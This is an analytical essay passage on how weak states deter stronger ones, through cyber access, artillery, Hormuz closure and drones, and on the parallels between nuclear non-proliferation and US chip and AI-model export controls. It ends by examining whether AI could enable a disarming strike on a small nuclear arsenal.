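Syria had not given up all its chemical weapons. After another sarin attack in April 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian air base. A year later, after a chemical attack in the town of Douma, it joined Britain and France in firing about 100 missiles at three sites. All three governments kept their strikes small, largely to avoid hitting Russian forces, and there is little sign that they feared Syrian chemical retaliation. Reports of chemical attacks became rare after 2018. The strikes may have deterred Assad,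 but he had also recaptured most of the rebel areas near Damascus and had less use for the weapons.

### Why secret cyber access makes a poor threat

A state that wants to threaten a cyberattack on a power grid usually needs a way into the grid's computers that the operators don't know about. If the state proves that it has one, the operators will look for the flaw and close it, but keeping it secret deters nobody. A nuclear test doesn't create this problem, because knowing that a bomb works does not help the enemy disable it.

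The harm is also hard to predict, since an attacker can't rehearse on the real target. In 2012 malware that American officials blamed on Iran wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, but oil production continued. In December 2015 hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, but engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating switches by hand.

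Some secret access lasts for years. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese state hackers had been inside some infrastructure networks for at least five years, and published details so that operators could remove them. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at a private meeting in late 2024, Chinese officials had indirectly linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan. If the report is right, China got some deterrent value from the intrusions, though only after they had been partly exposed. A weak state would find it harder to maintain enough access for some of it to survive such a clean-up.

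AI speeds up both cyberattacks and software repair. In a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in software and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. That November the AI company Anthropic reported that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its model to do most of the work in attacks on about 30 organisations, a few of which succeeded. AI models have become much more capable since then.

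Faster repair makes cyber threats less durable. Suppose defenders have a 5 percent chance of closing a particular flaw each month. An attacker then has a 54 percent chance of still being able to use it after a year. If AI raises the monthly chance to 20 percent, that figure falls to 7 percent. AI may also help the attacker find new flaws, so the number of attacks could rise even as each flaw becomes less dependable. But a weak state would need to find flaws faster than a stronger state with better AI could close them.

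### Artillery and rockets

North Korea's artillery does much better on all these tests. A 2020 RAND study estimated that it could kill or wound from several thousand to more than 200,000 people within an hour, depending on its targets. South Korea can see many of the guns and would know at once who had fired them. Many are in hardened positions, so an attacker could not destroy them all before they fired, although firing would make them easier targets.

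North Korea's artillery was part of a larger conventional threat. In May 1994 American commanders told Bill Clinton that another Korean war would cause 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in its first 90 days. These estimates help explain why Washington was cautious before North Korea had a bomb, and they make the country the best case for conventional deterrence. But an opponent can reduce its exposure, as the American command in South Korea did in 2018 when it moved its headquarters from central Seoul to a base about 65 kilometres further south, out of range of most of the guns. North Korea's leaders also went on to build nuclear weapons at great cost, which suggests that they did not think artillery was enough.

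Hezbollah was supposed to give Iran a similar threat against Israel. Before 2024, outside estimates of its arsenal ranged from 120,000 to 200,000 rockets and missiles, and Israeli planners expected thousands of launches a day in a full-scale war. After Israel attacked in September 2024, Hezbollah managed a few hundred on its heaviest days. Its rockets were most clearly meant to prevent an Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear sites, but when Israel bombed those sites in June 2025, the group stayed out of the war. It joined in March 2026, after Ali Khamenei's death, and Israel responded by occupying southern Lebanon.

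According to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, arming allied groups let Iran attack its enemies while denying involvement, which reduced the risk of reprisals. But this deniability also made the groups a weaker deterrent, because a threat of punishment works best when its source is unmistakable. Iran also tried to keep Hezbollah out of the fighting after October 2023, partly because it feared that the war would spread to its own territory. This let Israel fight Hamas first and turn to Hezbollah later.

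### Iran's missiles

Iran's own missiles were easier to attribute but did limited damage. Iran fired about 550 ballistic missiles at Israel in the twelve-day war of June 2025. Israel and the United States shot down most of them, and the rest killed about 30 people, far fewer than Israel had been prepared to accept.

The United States reportedly used more than 150 of its most advanced interceptors against the missiles in those twelve days, about a quarter of its stock. A longer war might have left Israel more exposed, which may have made the ceasefire more attractive. But Israel and the United States had hit most of the targets they wanted by then, so it is unclear how much the interceptor shortage mattered.

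In 2026 Iran also fired at the Gulf states, which had more to lose from a long war and might have pressed Washington to stop. Instead, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait and Bahrain attacked Iran. Threatening a stronger state's friends can restrain that state, as in Korea, but carrying out the threat can bring those friends into the war.

### Closing the Strait of Hormuz

Iran did far more economic damage by closing the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. The International Energy Agency estimates that oil flows through the strait fell from about 20 million barrels a day before the war to an average of 2.7 million from March to May 2026. In April the agency's head, Fatih Birol, said the world was losing about 13 million barrels a day, compared with 5 million in each of the oil shocks of the 1970s (Fortune, 2026). The price of one North Sea crude peaked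 at nearly $145 a barrel that month, according to New Energy World.

By 19 November the total loss had reached 2.8 billion barrels of oil and 60 billion cubic metres of gas, according to Sputnik's *Global Market Lost 2.8Bln Barrels of Oil Due to Middle East Crisis* (2026). The lost oil equals nearly four weeks of world consumption.

The International Monetary Fund, or IMF, changed its forecasts for 2026 accordingly. Fortune (2026) gives the figures for January and April, and Jordan News' *Middle East War to Slow Global Economic Growth to 3% in 2026* gives those for July:

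| Forecast made in | World growth in 2026 | World inflation in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January, before the war | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| April | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| July | 3.0% | 4.7% |

Without the war, the IMF would have raised its growth forecast to 3.4 percent in April, its chief economist told AFP in a report carried by Al-Monitor (2026). The July forecast was 0.4 percentage points lower than that, a difference of nearly half a trillion dollars of output. This is only a rough measure of the damage, because other conditions also changed and AI investment offset some of the loss.

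The prospect of this damage did not prevent the attack. Iran had threatened to close the strait many times, and America's military chiefs reportedly warned Trump that it might. He expected Iran to give in first and thought the navy could reopen the strait if necessary. He had some reason to doubt the threat, since Iran depended on the strait for its own exports and had left it open during the 2025 war. The threat became much easier to believe once Iran's government was fighting for survival, but by then the war had begun.

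Most of the harm also fell on other countries. In 2024 about 84 percent of the crude oil passing through the strait went to Asia, while the United States exports more oil than it imports. As a hypothetical example, suppose victory is worth 100 units to the attacker and closing the strait causes 400 units of harm worldwide. If the attacker bears 15 percent of that harm, it loses 60 and still gains 40 by attacking. It would hold back only if victory were worth less than 60.

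The closure of the strait probably helped end the heaviest bombing. The ceasefire of 8 April, 39 days into the war, was supposed to include reopening the strait, and the June memorandum lifted both Iran's blockade and the American one. Iran therefore had something to trade that bombing had not destroyed. But control of the strait also gave Washington a new reason to fight, and Iran's attacks on ships ended the ceasefire in July. The closure may therefore have prolonged a smaller war after helping to shorten the large one. It also hurt Trump politically, since many observers blamed the Republicans' defeat in November partly on the war's economic effects.

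Iran's ability to threaten shipping has survived months of American attacks. By late August the United States had cleared mines from the main shipping lanes, but attacks on ships continued into October. But the economic effect has weakened. The market had a surplus of oil when the war began, and governments released 400 million barrels from emergency stocks. In mid-October traffic through the strait was still below normal, yet the region's total oil exports were slightly above their pre-war level because producers were sending more by other routes.

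If the danger lasts, importers and producers will adapt further. Headwaters Wire's *IEA says Hormuz crisis likely to leave lasting marks on energy sector* (2026) describes a scenario in which the oil the world needs through the strait falls to 8.5 million barrels a day in 2030 and less than 2 million by 2035. Iran would then have lost most of this leverage by using it. A state that threatens to destroy a city does not face the same problem, because moving a city out of danger is much harder than building a pipeline to bypass the strait.

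### Cheap drones

Drones could let weak states threaten punishment even if they have no strait to block or enemy capital nearby. A Small Wars Journal article that presents drones as a substitute for nuclear weapons estimates that Ukraine will make more than five million in 2026. According to the article, Russia has been unable to stop this by bombing because production is spread over so many sites. Drones therefore survive attack well, and a government can display them without making them useless.

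Drones do much less harm than nuclear weapons. A typical long-range attack drone carries about 50 kilograms of explosive, so it would take about 300,000 of them to match the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb. Most of Ukraine's drones are much smaller and have a short range. Drones can do more damage than their explosive weight suggests by hitting refineries or power stations, but the victim can repair many of these between attacks.

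Neither of the article's examples shows drones preventing a war. Iran already had a large drone force when Israel and the United States attacked it in 2025 and again in 2026. Ukraine built most of its force after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, so its experience cannot show whether such a force would have deterred Russia. By August 2026 Ukrainian drones were reaching Moscow and contributing to petrol shortages, but Russia was still fighting.

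Drones make defence expensive when the defender has to fire a missile costing millions of dollars at a drone costing tens of thousands. The attacker's advantage may not last, because defenders can use cheap drones too. The $2,500 Ukrainian drone that Small Wars Journal cites as an example of low cost is an interceptor, built to shoot down other drones.

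## Why do dominant states try to stop the spread of weapons, and do limits on AI follow the same pattern?

A weapon that lets a weak state hold off a strong one limits the strong state's freedom to act. Kroenig (2009), in *Beyond Optimism and Pessimism*, uses this point to predict which states will mind most when another country gets the bomb. A state that can send forces to fight in that country loses most, because it can no longer threaten or invade it so freely. A state that could never send forces there loses less and may even gain, since the new bomb mainly restrains countries stronger than itself.

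That would explain why the United States, which can fight almost anywhere, has worked so hard to prevent proliferation. The theory fits some neighbours of would-be nuclear states less well. Kuwait could not invade Iran, but it has good reason to fear an Iranian bomb.

Gavin (2015), in *Strategies of Inhibition*, argues that stopping the spread of nuclear weapons has been a separate aim of American policy since 1945. He groups measures that scholars usually study apart, from treaties and alliances to sanctions and preventive attacks. In his account, the United States used them to protect itself from nuclear attack and preserve its freedom of action, and it used them on friends as well as enemies. Soon after the Second World War, for example, it cut off promised nuclear cooperation with Britain, which had helped it build the first bombs.

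Some historians think Gavin overstates how consistent the policy was. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said Washington still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". Leopoldo Nuti, one of the reviewers in Maddux and Macdonald (2017), *Article Review Forum 68*, concludes that the United States put Cold War strategy ahead of non-proliferation when the two conflicted.

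### Why Washington and Moscow cooperated

In the 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower thought the further spread of nuclear weapons was inevitable, and American officials considered letting some allies have them. By the late 1960s the United States opposed almost any other country getting the bomb. The political scientist Nicholas Miller argues that China's first test in 1964 changed American policy by persuading officials that each new nuclear state would lead others to follow. In a roundtable on Miller's book (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), Andrew Coe objects that Washington later managed to stop most other countries, so this domino effect cannot have been very strong. John F. Kennedy's administration had also begun discouraging allies from getting nuclear weapons in 1961, before the Chinese test.

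In 2015, Coe and Jane Vaynman proposed instead that the superpowers colluded. If the United States let its friends build bombs, the Soviet Union would let its friends do the same. Neither would gain much over the other, and both would lose influence over allies that no longer needed protection.

The superpowers had to cooperate to keep their allies from getting the bomb. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a superpower gains 3 when its own allies get the bomb and loses 5 when its rival's allies do. If both superpowers allow it, each ends up with −2, and if both forbid it, each gets 0. But either would get 3 by allowing it while the other forbids it, so restraint lasts only if each expects the other to retaliate for cheating.

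Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears of a West German bomb and to the rough nuclear equality the superpowers had reached. These explanations are compatible, since fear of a West German bomb is one reason Moscow would have wanted such a deal.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the two superpowers lacked the means to coerce every country, so the system also needed most states to comply willingly. Many did because the NPT made it less likely that their neighbours would get the bomb. Ireland, which had no prospect of projecting military power abroad, sponsored the 1961 United Nations resolution that led towards the treaty. This is evidence against the idea that the NPT serves only strong states.

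The treaty benefits a state least when its main enemy is the dominant power, because its neighbours' restraint does not protect it from the United States. Exceptions for favoured countries also weaken the bargain. Perkovich asks how governments that made trade and security accommodations for nuclear-armed India can expect other states to accept limits on producing their own nuclear fuel.

### Guarantees and supplier controls

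*Friendly Proliferation and the Future of the Japan-US Alliance* (Montgomery and Yoshihara, 2026) describes two groups in Washington that now question the guarantees that have discouraged allies from building their own bombs. One wants the United States to do less abroad, and the other wants it to concentrate on China. Members of both have suggested that a few friendly countries could have nuclear weapons. This makes some sense by Kroenig's reasoning, because the United States would lose less from proliferation if it planned to fight in fewer places.

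Montgomery and Yoshihara reply that the change could increase America's burdens. If Japan started building a bomb, it would become a bigger target for its rivals before it had a working deterrent. Washington would probably have to help it finish quickly and then keep supporting it against conventional attacks.

Supplier controls restrict access to the means of building nuclear weapons but do not address why states want them. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, which showed American officials how civil exports could contribute to a bomb. The main exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on export restrictions. Such controls can slow a weapons programme, but the Khan network showed that a determined buyer may find another supplier.

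### The hidden effect of sanctions

Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes that are already under way. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that they succeeded in three of 22 cases, but argues that this figure misses their main effect, which is to deter governments from starting programmes.

Suppose 20 states want the bomb and 15 of them depend heavily on the United States. If a credible threat of sanctions deters all 15, only the five isolated states start programmes. If sanctions then stop one of those five, the recorded success rate is 20 percent, even though the threat and the sanctions together have stopped 16 of the 20.

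To test this, Miller used worldwide data from 1950 to 2000 and gauged dependence by measures such as trade, aid and the presence of American troops. In 1976 and 1977 Congress passed laws that cut off aid to countries acquiring sensitive nuclear technology without full inspections, which made the threat of sanctions much more credible. Miller found that dependent countries then became less likely than others to start programmes, as would be expected if the threat mattered. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have since.

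South Korea and Taiwan had started their weapons programs before the sanctions laws passed, so the threat of sanctions surprised them, and both gave in. Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea depended much less on the United States and had less to lose. Sanctions are therefore least effective against the recalcitrant states that Monteiro's theory is about, because Washington has little trade or aid left to withdraw from a government it has already isolated.

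The timing has other possible explanations. Fuhrmann points out in the roundtable that the NPT came into force in 1970, so the treaty may account for some of the change. Miller controls for whether each country had joined, but the treaty could also have changed the behaviour of countries outside it. Supplier controls tightened in the same years, so the three explanations are hard to separate statistically.

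Even a dependent state has to believe that it will be spared if it shows restraint, and a lack of such assurance undermined the 2015 deal with Iran. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that American conduct towards Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea has seriously damaged this belief. Sanctions also lose force when another great power buys what the target sells. Anderson, Bell and Tretter (2023), in *The End of Inhibition?*, note that Iran sold more oil to China in 2022, under American sanctions, than in 2017, without them.

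### Limits on chips

American limits on AI began with hardware. Training and running the most capable AI models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China the best of these chips and much of the equipment for making them, and it refused most applications. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The department tightened the rules in 2023, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below the limits, and in late 2024 extended them to the fast memory that AI chips need.

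In January 2025 Joe Biden's administration extended the controls to most of the world through a three-tier rule. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy chips almost freely. Most other countries faced caps, which their companies could exceed by meeting security conditions. China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. The rule also restricted exports of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published them.

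The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, and turned to deals with individual governments. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip though not its best, in return for a quarter of the revenue. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The offer shows that the administration did not put the US lead above everything else.

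### Limits on models

In 2026 the US government also began to control who could use the best American models. An executive order of 2 June told security agencies to build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and to design a system for developers to volunteer unreleased models for review (Reddy, *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*). Ten days later the government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5, an episode that the Brennan Center (2026) calls chaotic. Anthropic withdrew the model altogether and restored it on 1 July.

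OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that, under government pressure, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). In August the administration reportedly finished its "voluntary framework" but did not publish it. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the framework is voluntary in name only.

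These measures do not clearly amount to a non-proliferation policy. The official concern was that the models could help people in any country carry out cyberattacks. A commentary in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggests that the Fable ban had more to do with the administration's quarrel with Anthropic over military uses of its models. But the ban showed foreign governments, including friendly ones, that Washington could cut off their access within days.

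### How far behind China is

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) of the research group Epoch AI estimate how much computing power the chip controls have left China with. They studied a large AI data centre in Inner Mongolia owned by Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer. They counted the cooling units on each building in satellite images, calculated how much heat these could remove, and inferred how much electricity the computers inside could use. They then used estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips the buildings probably held.

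The result was about 113,000 Huawei chips, equal in performance to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Huawei's site has about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. The 90 percent range for the Huawei site is 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. Only two other Chinese sites that Epoch AI examined seemed likely to match Huawei's.

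National production matters more than any one site, and two estimates of Huawei's output put China far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's total output of computing power at about one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations argues that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output, which implies a much wider gap.

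Smuggling narrows the gap somewhat. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. Epoch AI calculates that if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much fast memory as China is expected to supply in 2028, its output would reach only 11 percent of Nvidia's. That calculation leaves out finished Nvidia chips, which smugglers can also bring in. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries over the internet, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot tell how they get round the controls unless cloud companies have to identify their customers.

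Software is much harder to restrict. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. The best open-weight models are Chinese and are some months behind the best American models. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run some popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

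### Uranium and chips

The two systems of control compare as follows:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips and the machines that make them |
| Detection | Inspectors can measure material, but states can hide plants | Satellites can find large data centres but not see what they are doing |
| Civil use | Mainly electricity and medicine | Almost any kind of office work or research |
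| Copying | Each bomb needs new material | Anyone with the weights can copy a model almost for free |
| Offer to those who abstain | Civil nuclear help, more security and a promise of disarmament | Access to American chips and models, on terms Washington can change |
| Response to exclusion | Some states built their own plants | China is expanding its own chip industry |

People who find the comparison useful usually start with advanced chips, the scarce input for AI. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a few governments can control supply even more tightly than they control enrichment equipment. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that governments track AI chips much as they track enriched uranium. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, say the nuclear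 case is also worth studying because it offers the longest record of hostile superpowers making agreements they could check.

Fujimoto and Benz also explain why those agreements would be hard to copy. Private companies lead AI development, the technology is digital, and it may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. Compliance would also be hard to check. Under a 1987 treaty, American inspectors measured neutrons from the warheads to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show what an AI model is able to do.

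The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject the non-proliferation approach more broadly. In a 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that the knowledge needed to build powerful models is already widespread, so restricting access to them would take drastic measures and still eventually fail. They also argued that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather strengthen society's defences against misuse.

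Much of this dispute depends on what gives a state its advantage. If having a good model is enough, the controls have already failed, because good models are available with open weights. If the advantage comes from running huge numbers of AI agents at once, or from training the next model first, a state with open weights but few chips remains far behind. That state can still run the model on the chips it has, whereas a government with a bomb design but no uranium has nothing it can use.

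Exclusion from AI also does more harm to a country because AI has so many civil uses. A country without enrichment can still buy reactor fuel, and one without nuclear power can burn gas. A country cut off from advanced AI might fall behind in most industries, so it has more reason to resist, and foreign companies have more reason to sell to it. The three-tier rule came closest to an NPT-style bargain, because it offered more chips to those who accepted security conditions, but it lasted only four months. In November 2025 the United States approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one Saudi and one Emirati, on security and reporting conditions. Washington can make such deals with countries it wants as partners, but they offer nothing to an uncooperative state.

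Countries denied a technology have sometimes built it themselves. Britain tested its own bomb in 1952, six years after Congress ended nuclear cooperation. China had already been subsidising its chip industry for years before the 2022 export controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a strong reason to buy from Huawei. The results so far are mixed. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in fast memory supply to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its lead in computing power per unit of memory to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

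The largest difference is that the nuclear system rested on two rivals agreeing to deny the bomb to others, while the chip controls are one rival's attempt to hold back the other. China therefore has no reason to help enforce them, and it could supply chips to the states that Washington excludes. For now it has few to spare. In September 2026 Huawei shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, according to Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

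The market for nuclear reactors suggests what could happen if that changes. Anderson and colleagues report that American companies had supplied only four of the 33 foreign-built reactors started since 2000, while Russia and China had supplied 19. When the United States asked Vietnam in 2014 for a binding promise not to enrich uranium, Vietnam could buy reactors from Russia or Japan on easier terms, and the United States settled for a statement of intent.

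## Could AI let a leading state disarm or block a small nuclear force?

A small nuclear arsenal could still deter a country whose lead in AI gave it a large military advantage over all others, if even one warhead might get through. To remove that danger, the country would have to find and destroy the weapons, block the order to fire them, or shoot down whatever survived. No country has shown that it can do this to a well-hidden force, and researchers disagree about whether AI will change that.

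### How few weapons an attacker can miss

In the earlier calculation, an attacker should hold back if the chance of retaliation exceeds 2 percent. The table uses the same survival formula to show roughly how often a first strike could miss a weapon without exceeding that limit.

| Weapons | No missile defence | Defence stops half | Defence stops 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
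| 60 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 1,500 | 1 in 300 |
| 600 | 1 in 30,000 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

A strike with a 90 percent chance of destroying each weapon misses one in ten on average. Against 60 weapons, about the size of North Korea's arsenal, an attacker that wanted to keep the risk of a retaliatory missile getting through to about 2 percent could miss only about one weapon in 3,000, or one in 300 if its defences stopped 90 percent of the surviving missiles. A leader willing to run a 10 percent risk could accept about one miss in 570 without defences, or one in 57 with them.

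Even an attacker that knows where all 60 weapons are could fail to destroy them all. If it fires one warhead at each, and each warhead has a 99 percent chance of destroying its target, there is a 45 percent chance that at least one weapon survives. Firing two at each target reduces this to 0.6 percent, provided that their failures are unrelated. The United States has enough warheads to do that, so finding the weapons is the harder part.

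### Finding mobile launchers

American satellites, aircraft and listening posts probably already collect more data on mobile missiles than analysts can study. AI can sort the data faster, and it can be trained on pictures of launchers in public military parades. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2025 that AI is unlikely to end nuclear deterrence. But in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Winter-Levy accepts that finding launchers is in many ways the kind of pattern-recognition problem that suits AI.

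Better sensors will take longer. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, and *AI and ISR* suggests that a moderately sized fleet could watch most of the likely deployment areas almost continuously. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects the United States to launch the first satellite of such a fleet in 2028. With existing sensors, the attackers failed to destroy all of Iran's launchers in 2026.

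False alarms are another obstacle. Suppose North Korea has 200 launchers among 100,000 other large vehicles, and an AI system recognises 99 percent of the launchers but mistakes 1 percent of the other vehicles for them. It would flag 198 launchers and 1,000 other vehicles, and miss two launchers. Looking again helps if the errors are random, but a good disguise may cause the same error every time.

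A mobile launcher can also move while a missile is in flight, and software cannot eliminate that delay. A launcher driving at 30 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 5 kilometres of its last known position after ten minutes, and within 15 kilometres after half an hour, which is nine times the area. According to Pimpale, a submarine-launched missile on a low path could cover 2,000 kilometres in ten minutes. The attacker could shorten the delay by keeping armed drones overhead, but these would have to survive in enemy airspace. Satellites might see a launcher enter a tunnel, but they couldn't see which way it went inside.

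### Fooling the search

A state doesn't need advanced AI to hide its launchers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention hanging nets over roads, deploying dummy launchers and driving the real ones faster. In a crisis, a state with anti-satellite weapons could also open gaps in the attacker's satellite coverage.

*To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* (Singer and Graham, 2025) describes Chinese soldiers already training to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, and to feed false data into an opponent's systems.

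Researchers at RAND, an American think tank, have argued for years that AI may help the side that is hiding. Two of them made an early case for this in *Military Deception* (War on the Rocks, 2019), where they asked whether deception is AI's "killer app". RAND's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) recommends that American forces use AI for deception. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable* describes the report's idea of "fog of war machines", software that coordinates decoys, generates fake radio traffic and times movements to gaps in satellite coverage.

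A weak state would find it harder to deceive an attacker's AI because it could not test its decoys against that AI, so it might rely on tricks the attacker had already learned to see through. But the attacker would also face uncertainty. If its search stopped turning up new launchers, it could not be sure whether it had found them all or the rest were well hidden.

The RAND researcher Edward Geist doubts that any computer could combine sensor data well enough for a disarming strike. As James Fearon summarises Geist's argument in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the problem is too complex and too much information is missing. Complexity may be the lesser barrier, because mathematical limits of this kind often apply to the hardest version of a problem, and searching one small country may be easier. Missing information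 is a firmer limit, because a computer cannot recover data that the sensors never recorded.

### Finding submarines

Submarines are harder to find than trucks because the oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it. Pimpale expects satellites to help. Their radar can detect the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface in some conditions, and their lasers might detect a submarine down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then have to follow it. Winter-Levy replies that most such drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position, and that a navy could create false targets by playing recordings of its submarines.

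Experts disagree about how long submarines will stay safe. Rose Gottemoeller has warned that sensors and data analysis may expose even moving targets such as submarines, according to *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, the Arms Control Association's review of Geist's book. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain dependable for at least 20 years.

AI could upset such long forecasts by speeding up research. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025) lists new ways of detecting undersea vehicles among the problems that AI agents might solve by trying huge numbers of ideas with little effort. This works best when answers are also easy to check, but a new detection method would eventually need trials at sea, which are slow and expensive.

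None of this affects North Korea yet, because it has not deployed any ballistic-missile submarines.

### Stopping the order to fire

An attacker could start by disabling the network that controls the weapons. Pimpale argues that AI could help confuse or delay an enemy's warning systems, citing the ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to find software flaws, but considers it unlikely that anyone could hack those systems outright. In *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025) expect attackers to use AI that can plan and carry out cyberattacks, but say its exact capabilities and timing are unknown.

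Fearon proposes disconnecting nuclear systems from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. Disconnection is not perfect protection, since Stuxnet reached isolated computers at Natanz. But an attacker usually needs lasting access to an isolated network, and the longer the attacker stays, the more likely the defenders are to notice. They may then mistake the intrusion for the start of a nuclear attack.

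Cutting communications would also gain only time, because the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons before the other side restored contact. It could even cause a launch if crews have orders to fire when they lose contact with their leaders. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander to retaliate if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to order retaliation if its leaders were dead, and North Korea's 2022 law provides for an automatic strike.

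A state could create new weaknesses by putting AI into its own command network. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* predicts that states will increasingly do this. Horowitz (2026) thinks that states less confident in their second-strike capability are more likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. If so, the states with the most vulnerable arsenals may also take the greatest risks with automation.

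### Striking quickly and intercepting the rest

A disarming strike has to hit every weapon within minutes, before surviving crews can fire. AI could help assign weapons to targets and change the plan as launchers move. Fearon doubts that AI could make the operation dependable, since thousands of steps would have to work the first time. Suppose a strike on a small arsenal has 600 steps, each with a 99.99 percent chance of working, and any failure would let a weapon escape. The chance of at least one failure is about 6 percent, three times the limit used above. Backup weapons would reduce the risk unless they shared the same faulty software.

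Mobile launchers would be easier to find in a surprise attack. Pimpale points out in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that Russia and China keep theirs at their bases in peacetime, so an attacker needs to track them only if the other side is on alert. The attacker would have to prepare its own forces without triggering that alert.

Missile defence would then have to stop any weapons that escaped. Pimpale imagines the United States using AI to cut costs and adding about 100,000 interceptors in orbit to its 44 on the ground. Interceptors in low orbit circle the Earth about every 90 minutes, so most would be out of reach when a missile took off. If, for illustration, one in 1,000 were in reach and each had an even chance of hitting, the 100 shots would have a 99 percent chance of stopping every missile in a salvo of ten. The chance of stopping all 50 missiles that North Korea could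 have by 2035 would be less than one in a million.

It is uncertain how much AI would cut the cost of missile defence. Winter-Levy estimates that a defence that might block North Korea's long-range missiles would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years, or $175 billion a year. Pimpale thinks AI could make military hardware ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, which would reduce that to $17.5 billion a year. He bases this on the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their budgets on research, 21 to 22 percent on administration and the rest on production. If AI did all the research and administration for free, production would still cost 31 to 51 percent of the current total. A tenfold saving would therefore also require cutting production costs by about 68 to 80 percent. Pimpale argues that much of the cost of production is also skilled desk work, but the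 companies would still have to pay for factories, materials and launches.

Attackers can also defeat defences cheaply. In space, a light decoy follows the same path as a heavy warhead, and a state can disguise its missile tests to mislead AI trained on them. Winter-Levy and Fearon both suggest that a state facing a near-perfect defence could smuggle a bomb into the enemy's country. That would be a desperate choice for a weak state, because if the enemy found even one device, it could start the war the weak state hoped to prevent.

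### One shared flaw or one hidden weapon

The table at the start leaves out the danger that one flaw in a shared communications system could disable every weapon at once. In the example of 60 weapons and a strike with a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, a cyberattack with an even chance of disabling them all would halve the risk of retaliation from 45 percent to about 23 percent. Reducing the risk to 2 percent would require a cyberattack with about a 96 percent chance of working. A very reliable cyberattack could therefore make up for imperfect tracking.

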